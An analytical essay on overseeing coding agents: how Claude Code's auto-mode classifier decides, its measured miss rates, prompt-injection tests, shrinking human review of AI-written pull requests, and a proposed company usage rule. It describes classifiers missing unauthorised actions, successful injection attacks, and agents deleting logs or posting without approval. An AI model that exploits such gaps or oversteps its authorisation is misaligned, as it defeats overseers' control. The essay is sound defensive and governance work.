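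With an 84% reduction, a developer who used to see 100 prompts a day would see 16, each about something unusual. This ought to help, but the figure measures only the drop in interruptions and doesn't show how many harmful actions were stopped.

Users also choose to see fewer approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. By the summer, according to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

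Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Users also interrupt mainly for reasons other than danger. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stepping in also requires someone to be watching, which is less likely with an agent started from chat.

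### How auto mode decides

Most actions in auto mode never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sorts them as follows:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do those covered by the user's own narrow rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because version control lets people inspect them later.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, goes to the classifier.

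The classifier first answers yes or no without reasoning, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, the model reviews the same material, reasoning step by step, and can reverse the decision. The first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second reduced this to 0.4% but also let more dangerous actions through.

The classifier checks whether the user authorised the action, not just whether it relates to the task. A user who says "clean up my branches" has not authorised the agent to delete a batch of them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it read. Anthropic removed these so that neither the agent nor a stranger's text could sway the decision. A separate check scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an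 attack.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to ask a person. If it is running without an interface, there is nobody to ask, so the process stops.

Anthropic measured the whole system on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Number | Origin | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions | 10,000 | Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
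| Actions beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Real sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later | 17% of dangerous actions missed |
| Attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Generated for the test | 5.7% of dangerous actions missed |

The 17% figure comes closest to measuring real mistakes, but it represents only about nine actions. With a sample that small, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which might be harder for a classifier to spot too. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.

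Auto mode misses far more unauthorised actions when requests are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on 128 infrastructure requests that had a clear aim but left the target, the risk or the possible extent of the damage unclear. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised ones. More than a third of the 253 were file edits inside the project, which auto mode's classifier does not check. Among the 160 actions it evaluated, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

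Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the kind of task, since they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Their result is still a warning for team chat, where requests like "please fix this" are common and the agent has to work out from the thread what "this" is.

### Later tests of auto mode

Ji and colleagues ran their test in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. In a two-week trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the code and systems it was protecting. Its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of these attacks came from a set Anthropic had not seen, so the improvement was not limited to known examples.

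Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. It tried 72 attacks ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If repeated runs of one attack tend to end the same way, this is closer to 72 observations than to 720, and the true success rate for attacks of this kind could be as high as 4%. The result also shows little about the classifier, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks even with permission checks off, when only 0.09% succeeded on average.

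A few weeks later Johann Rehberger, who had found the link-preview flaw in Anthropic's Slack server, reported an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack succeeded in three or four runs out of five, depending on the version. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking for confirmation, but points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers.

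Data from real use gives some support to Anthropic's claim. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

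Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) also reports that Anthropic favours fixed limits on files, networks and execution over relying only on prompts or a model's judgement.

A classifier like this is also harder to use in a shared channel, because Anthropic's design relies on separating what the user wrote from what the agent read. In the refund thread, the engineer's request, the contractor's advice and a customer's pasted email all arrive as Slack messages. If the classifier treats all of them as user messages, the customer could appear to authorise an action. If it counts only the engineer's "please fix this", it has almost no evidence of what he wanted.

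### Review of the finished pull request

Most companies rely on a colleague to review the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to review at a software company after its chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

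By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Total volume had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
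| A human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and about 99 had no human review, nine times as many as before. The typical reviewer also gave about twice as many approvals without comments each month, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. An approval without a comment isn't necessarily careless, since a reviewer may read a small change closely and find nothing wrong.

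Despite this, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. He and his colleagues also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it declined from 91% to 85%. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable because reverts should have risen if the company had started merging many changes that immediately broke its product.

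Flat revert rates do not show that reviewers caught the defects, because a revert happens only if someone notices the problem and undoes the whole change. Many teams repair a fault with a new pull request instead. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones, though developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

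Although the revert rate did not rise, reverts per developer rose 1.4 times as the total number of changes grew. And a security flaw, such as a missing signature check on the refund page, may go unnoticed until someone abuses it.

The data don't show why reverts stayed flat while human review declined. The automated reviewers may have made up for the lost human review, the AI's code may have improved, or human review may have been catching few of the faults that lead to reverts. A company that cut human review based on these data would be guessing at the effect.

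### Whether reviewers find the defects

Studies of open-source projects also find that people leave much AI-written code unreviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human pull requests within the same GitHub repositories. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. When people took part, they more often steered an agent than judged the code on their own. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review.

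Pull requests made with AI are reviewed less often, but this may be due to who submits them as much as to the AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use were reviewed by another person, and the typical rate for those with AI was 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

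Where people do review AI-written code, they seem to take it seriously. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labeled as AI drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size and took about 20% longer from first review to merge, but the number of review rounds did not differ. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), studied 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, but their checks of the two were largely similar.

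These studies measure whether people review code, how long they take and what they say about it. They don't show how many defects or security flaws the reviewers found or missed. Measuring that requires giving reviewers code with known faults.

Researchers could test human reviewers with the same plausible but wrong patches, and the same scoring, that *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) uses for AI reviewers. The paper reports that 6,973 patches for Django, a popular framework for building websites, had passed their tests, but a further evaluation had rejected 1,162 of them (16.7%). It scores a reviewer on two errors, accepting a wrong patch and rejecting a correct one.

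Wrongly accepting bad patches and wrongly rejecting good ones both matter, because a reviewer who rejects everything never lets a fault through. Suppose a person reviews 1,000 such patches, accepting 40% of the wrong ones and 90% of the correct ones. She would accept about 67 wrong patches and 750 correct ones, and reject about 83 correct ones. About 8% of the merged code would be wrong, half the rate without any review. These acceptance rates are invented, and a company would need to know the real ones for people reviewing an agent's code.

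### A trial of approvals in a chat channel

In the experiments by Anthropic and Yan, each person decided alone. A chat channel could make approval worse, because members may assume somebody else has read the request or feel rushed when a product manager is waiting for the fix. It could also make approval better, because more people might notice the mistake. Neither experiment can show which effect is stronger.

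A trial could compare three ways of asking for approval in teams that already use a chat-triggered agent:

- a private prompt to the requester
- a button in the channel that any authorised member can press
- a button in the channel that only a named colleague, who did not make the request, can press

The researchers would randomly assign each team to one of these. Team members would agree beforehand that some requests might be tests, but wouldn't be told which ones or when. One request in 40 would be planted, such as one to send a settings file to an outside address or to give a reporting account wider access to the payments database. As in Anthropic's experiment, only the text of the planted request would be false, and approving it would do nothing.

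The planted requests have to be rare, because people who expect a trap check more carefully. The trial also has to run for weeks, since Anthropic's testers got worse with practice. A team that gets five requests a working day would see 200 in eight weeks, and five of those would be planted.

For each request, the researchers would record who approved it, how long that person took and whether they opened the details first. They would also count the harmless requests that people refused. If one member spots a planted request and says so in the channel, everyone else becomes more alert, so the researchers should also analyse each team's first planted request separately.

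The trial would need many teams. Suppose people catch 30% of harmful requests in private and 15% in a channel. Detecting that difference with the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power) takes about 121 planted requests for each method if all decisions are independent. Decisions within a team are not independent, so the trial needs more requests. If the correlation within a team is 0.2 and each team gets five planted requests, it needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many. That makes about 218 requests, or 44 teams, for each method and 132 teams for all three. Only a very large company, or several companies together, could run it.

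The same trial could test what the request should show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions using four screens. One was a conventional prompt, and another added the details of the action. The other two gave the same facts about the agent's earlier steps and the rules that applied, but one listed them by time and the other arranged them around their combined consequences. In a channel, the screen arranged by consequences might show that a harmless-looking test file contains a customer's record the agent had read ten minutes earlier.

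A separate part would cover finished code. Researchers would plant pull requests with a known flaw, such as the missing signature check, and block them from merging even if reviewers approved them. Half of the reviewers would see the change on GitHub and half in a Slack Code channel with colleagues present. Some of the flawed changes should carry a human author's name, to show whether reviewers treat an agent's code differently.

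A smaller company could find out whether its own approval step works at all, though it could not measure the differences between methods. If it planted 20 harmful requests over a few months and people approved every one, the company could be 95% confident that they approve more than 86% of such requests.

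## The case for a company-wide usage rule, and what it would say

People who approve an agent's actions miss many harmful ones, so a company depends heavily on what it decides before the agent starts, such as which code the agent can read and which hosts it can contact. A usage rule is binding and states who may use an agent, for what, with which access and with whose approval. Each team could write its own rule, or the company could have one for everyone.

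### Decisions that affect more than one team

The argument for a single rule has four steps:

1. One agent works across systems that belong to several teams.
2. Vendors' defaults differ, so a limit in one product may be missing from another.
3. Someone who widens an agent's access for one channel may not see the effect on other teams.
4. Some decisions therefore need one owner for the whole company.

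Agents cross team boundaries when companies use them as vendors suggest. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude answering a question by combining a Slack thread, a Drive document, a ticket and a data warehouse query. But if the website team's agent can reach only the website's repository and error log, its mistakes will mostly affect that team, so the team can reasonably set its own rule.

Different defaults matter because the products often work on the same code. If both Copilot and Claude Tag can reach the payments repository, a contractor who cannot get Copilot to change it may be able to ask Claude instead. The less restrictive product then determines how well the repository is protected.

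Defaults also change. Harmonic Security, which sells AI security, published *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's agent for general office work. The guide reports that Anthropic turned on its browser extension by default for Enterprise customers on 10 September unless an administrator had already disabled it. It also warns that a role with "All capabilities" gains each new feature automatically.

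In Claude Tag, a channel manager cannot change what the agent can reach in other channels. Access spreads to several channels when an administrator grants it at a wider scope. Pluto Security found that in July the console's set-up dialog recommended granting access to the whole workspace rather than a single channel. The console also listed private channels by an internal code, so an administrator reviewing access might not recognise them.

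Even so, giving one channel access can affect another team. If the payments channel gets a key to the data warehouse, its members can query the data team's tables through Claude, and nobody has to tell the data team.

Asking each system's owner for consent, instead of having a central owner, can miss the risk created by combining permissions. Suppose the data team lets the agent read the warehouse, the support team lets it read customers' tickets, and the documentation team lets it write to a public repository. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but together they give the agent private data, text from strangers and a way to publish, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

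None of the three teams had to consider the combination. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise the related questions of how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined and whether its users may see the result.

This is the best reason for a single owner, but it applies only to some decisions. The owner should decide which agents the company permits, what they may access across several teams' systems, and who can shut them down. Each team can still choose which of its bugs to give the agent. A ten-person start-up where everyone can read everything has much less to decide, and a half-page rule may be enough.

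### Official and professional guidance

The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May.

The agencies recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice literally would not let an agent fix its refund page, and Stripe and Ramp could hardly use agents as they do.

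Their other recommendations are easier to combine with such work:

- Write a policy that names who owns the risk and who is legally accountable.
- Keep a register of agents and deny access to any that are not on it.
- Extend access and autonomy in phases, and withdraw them after failures.
- Have the system's designers or operators, and never the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

The agencies would require approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as system resets, outbound network connections and the deletion of critical records. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, which could easily happen in a chat channel, an employee outside the IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

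NIST's work is at an earlier stage. The draft by Booth and colleagues, published in February 2026, consists largely of questions, such as how to limit an agent's rights when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. It lists software development and deployment as a possible subject for a demonstration project. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses and describes the project as still planned in November. NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, still invites comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

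NIST's *Back to the Future*, written by two of the draft's authors, gives firmer advice. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials, tied to the user or system operating it, and opposes shared credentials, long-lived keys and broad access. Claude Tag has its own accounts, but they are only weakly tied to any one person because everyone in a channel directs the same ones. *Back to the Future* also warns that asking for human approval too often teaches people to click "allow" without thinking, so a rule should not require approval for every action.

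OWASP, a community that publishes lists of common software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The risks it highlights include attackers taking over an agent's behaviour, misusing its tools or abusing its identity and privileges (OWASP, 2025). According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list introduces "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks.

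This is different from least privilege, which limits what the agent can reach. For example, a routine that checks the error log every hour may have only a read-only key, but it still starts work 24 times a day with nobody present. If one check each morning is enough, the company should run it once a day, even though the key's access can't be narrowed further. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* points out that agents reuse memory across sessions and roles, so a company's rule should cover shared notes as well as keys.

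None of this guidance binds a private company by itself. The agencies make recommendations and say their guide is not legal advice. NIST plans to produce a practice guide, and OWASP's list is voluntary. Data protection law, an industry regulator or a customer's contract may impose separate duties. The usage rule binds the company's staff if management adopts and enforces it.

### Objections to a central rule

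Vendor controls and ordinary code review may be enough for a company that uses one agent, gives it a few repositories and requires a colleague's approval for every change. But someone still has to choose the vendor's settings, and Pluto Security concludes that Claude Tag's security comes almost entirely from configuration. Code review also covers only code, so it would not have stopped the Meta agent's unapproved forum post, and it does not stop an agent from querying a customer database.

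The rule may also duplicate the company's existing access policy. The six agencies partly support this objection. They advise companies to handle AI security within established frameworks because AI systems are IT systems, but they acknowledge that controls designed for people do not always work for autonomous agents.

Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) describes a similar view among organisations that responded to NIST, including Okta and Cloudflare. They considered NIST's digital identity guidelines the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Okta and Cloudflare sell security products, so they have a reason to find gaps, but this gap is real. An ordinary access policy covers who can have an account in the data warehouse, but it may not cover who is allowed to give instructions to a program's account. The company can add a few pages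 on this to its existing policy.

Central decisions take time. Suppose a company has 25 teams, each team asks for two exceptions a month, and each exception takes half an hour to assess. The owner would spend 25 hours a month assessing them, and the teams would also spend time waiting. The company can reduce this work by approving common kinds of access in advance and leaving purely local decisions to the teams.

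Answering requests quickly helps keep the system secure, because staff who wait too long may turn to tools the company has not approved. An employee can switch to a personal Claude account on a work computer and escape the company's settings. According to Harmonic Security, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can block this on their own networks, but those on the Team plan cannot. The documented protection also doesn't cover mobile apps. A very strict rule could therefore leave a company worse off, because the company can see much of what Claude does in Slack but very little of what an engineer pastes into a personal account.

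Rules also go out of date. Harmonic first published its guide in March, and by 14 September it had reversed its advice on session transcripts, corrected a statement about which plans included Anthropic's Office tools, and withdrawn a figure for prompt injection. Its September edition states that Anthropic's Compliance API does not cover Claude Tag, but Anthropic now documents session transcripts for Enterprise customers.

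A company can keep the rule short and put the product settings on a separate sheet, with the date someone last checked each one. After a vendor redesigns its menus, the instructions for finding a setting may be out of date, but a rule such as "No agent may change live customer data without a person's approval" will still make sense.

Finally, a written rule may do nothing unless software enforces it. Claude Tag had no setting that required approval for a new routine, so a ban on routines without an owner would not have stopped Pluto's tester from creating one.

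A usage rule would, however, have given someone the job of looking for such routines and the authority to delete them. People also have to decide the settings, because software cannot detect that a contractor's project ended last week. The rule should therefore show which of its lines the software enforces, so that nobody relies on the software to block something that people are only asked not to do.

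### Starting with broad or narrow access

Anthropic observes that successful teams grant broad access from the start, which conflicts with the six agencies' advice to start with little access and add more. But Anthropic does not compare teams. Those that granted more access may also have had better administrators or more suitable work, so the observation does not show that broad access caused their success.

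A practical argument for Anthropic's view is that people will stop using an agent if it fails at its first five tasks because it cannot access anything. The company will then not learn which access would have helped.

The argument for starting with narrow access is stronger because too little access is easier to notice than too much. When Claude cannot reach something it needs, the task stalls and someone can ask for access. An unneeded key doesn't disrupt any task, so the company may discover the mistake only after a leak. Removing unused access later also requires good records of what the agent used, which Claude Tag's incomplete network export does not provide.

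Broad access is least risky in a private channel where every member already has the same access, because nobody there can use the agent to read something they couldn't open themselves. Text from a stranger can still mislead the agent. A company could try broad read-only access in one such channel for a month and use the results to decide what other channels need.

### A rule for a company of 200 engineers

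Suppose the company with the faulty refund page has 200 engineers in 25 teams. It uses Claude Tag on the Enterprise plan and keeps its code on GitHub. Its head of engineering security owns the rule and has a deputy. In the table, "setting" marks a line that software can enforce, and "conduct" marks one that people have to follow.

| Subject | Rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start the agent | Engineers and product managers who have taken a one-hour course. Contractors have guest accounts and may not start it. | Setting, through a custom role and the default for guests. Conduct for checking who took the course. |
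| Permitted channels | Channels on the owner's list. Any channel where the agent can change code or data must be private. No channels shared with other companies. | Setting for shared channels and blocked names. Conduct for the list and for reviewing members. |
| Repositories | Each channel gets its own team's repositories. Only the staff handbook is available everywhere. | Setting |
| Credentials | The agent has its own account in each system, read-only unless the system's owner agrees in writing. Administrators replace keys every 90 days. | Setting for the account's rights. Conduct for consent and replacement. |
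| Network access | Only hosts on the owner's list, with no wildcards. | Setting, except for web search |
| Routines | Each has a named owner and an end date no more than 90 days away, both in a shared register. | Conduct, with a weekly check |
| Approvals | Two engineers approve changes to payment and login code. Elsewhere, one engineer other than the requester approves. A second person approves any change that widens access to customer data. | Setting for the number of code approvals. Conduct for the rest. |
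| Logs | The company keeps logs from GitHub and connected systems for a year. Each month, security staff trace five of the agent's actions to their requesters. | Setting for storage, where the system allows it. Conduct for tracing. |
| Exceptions | The owner or deputy answers within one working day. Each exception ends after 14 days at the latest. | Conduct |
| Shutdown | Any employee in the channel may stop a task. The on-call security engineer may switch the agent off and disable its accounts without asking first. | Setting for the controls. Conduct for using them. |

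The line on repositories is the only one the company can enforce entirely through settings. The lines on routines and exceptions depend entirely on people, so the company should check those most often.

Claude's pull requests normally carry its app's name, so GitHub may count an approval from the engineer who asked for the change in Slack. If GitHub requires two approvals, at least one must come from someone else. Requiring two everywhere would also slow down changes that engineers write by hand, so the company requires them only for payment and login code, much as Amazon reportedly required two reviews for its most critical retail systems.

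For routines, the 90-day limit is a date in a register and is not enforced automatically. Each week a security engineer compares the register with the list of scheduled work in Anthropic's console and stops any routine that has expired or has no owner. Pluto Security also recommends removing employees from Claude Tag channels when they leave the company, since their routines can otherwise keep running after they have gone.

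Pluto reports that replacing or removing a connection in Claude Tag does not affect threads already running. To shut an agent down, the on-call engineer should therefore also disable its account in the connected system, which will then reject further requests. Practising this twice a year would show whether the engineer has the necessary rights in every system.

### One request under the rule

On Tuesday at 10 a.m., the monitoring program reports that the refund page is failing. A contractor posts the steps to reproduce the fault in the channel for payment problems, and an engineer mentions Claude there. Claude doesn't answer because the contractor is a guest.

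The engineer moves to the payments team's private channel, which has no guests, and describes the fault in his own words. This takes five minutes and keeps the customer's email out of the request. His role allows him to start the agent. Claude can read the payments repository and, through a read-only account, the error log.

Rewriting the request does not remove every risk, because the error log may contain whatever the customer typed into the form. The network list would block attempts to send data to an unknown website, but reviewers would have to catch a weakened signature check.

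Claude opens a draft pull request at 10:40. The engineer who requested the fix approves it, a colleague reads the change and approves it at 2 p.m., and the engineer merges it. Security staff can later follow the pull request's link to the Slack thread to see who made the request.

In another case, the support team wants a list on Friday at 4 p.m. of the 60 customers whose refunds failed, so that it can write to them. The payments channel's account cannot read customer records, so the engineer has to ask for an exception and wait for the owner, who has until Monday at 4 p.m. to answer under the rule. If the company had given every channel a key to the data warehouse, Claude could probably have produced the list in a few minutes.

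An engineer with personal access to the database could make the list by hand in half an hour, so the customers may not have to wait all weekend. But the company then pays an engineer to do work the agent could have done. If nobody with access is at work, 60 people hear about their refunds three days late.

The data team could prevent the next delay by creating a table with only order numbers and refund statuses. Claude could read that table without seeing names or addresses, and the support team could match the orders to customers in its own system. If the owner grants the same exception three times, the company should look for a narrow permanent solution like this.

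### Checking whether people follow the rule

The weekly comparison of routines gives the company one measure of compliance. If the console shows 20 routines and the register has a current owner and end date for 14 of them, 70% comply. Security staff can ask about the other six and stop those that nobody claims.

Requests for exceptions are harder to interpret, because a drop may mean either that the standard access now fits people's work or that they have given up asking and use personal accounts. Harmonic Security recommends monitoring the network for Claude traffic from accounts the company does not manage, but this will miss people who use their own phones.

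The company can also ask its engineers anonymously whether they have used an unapproved agent for work in the past month, and why. Suppose 120 of the 200 reply and 18 say yes. That is 15% of those who replied, but the share of all 200 could be from 9% to 49%, depending on what the other 80 did. The reasons may be more useful than the percentage. If most of the 18 wanted access to the same test database, the owner can provide a safe way to use it.
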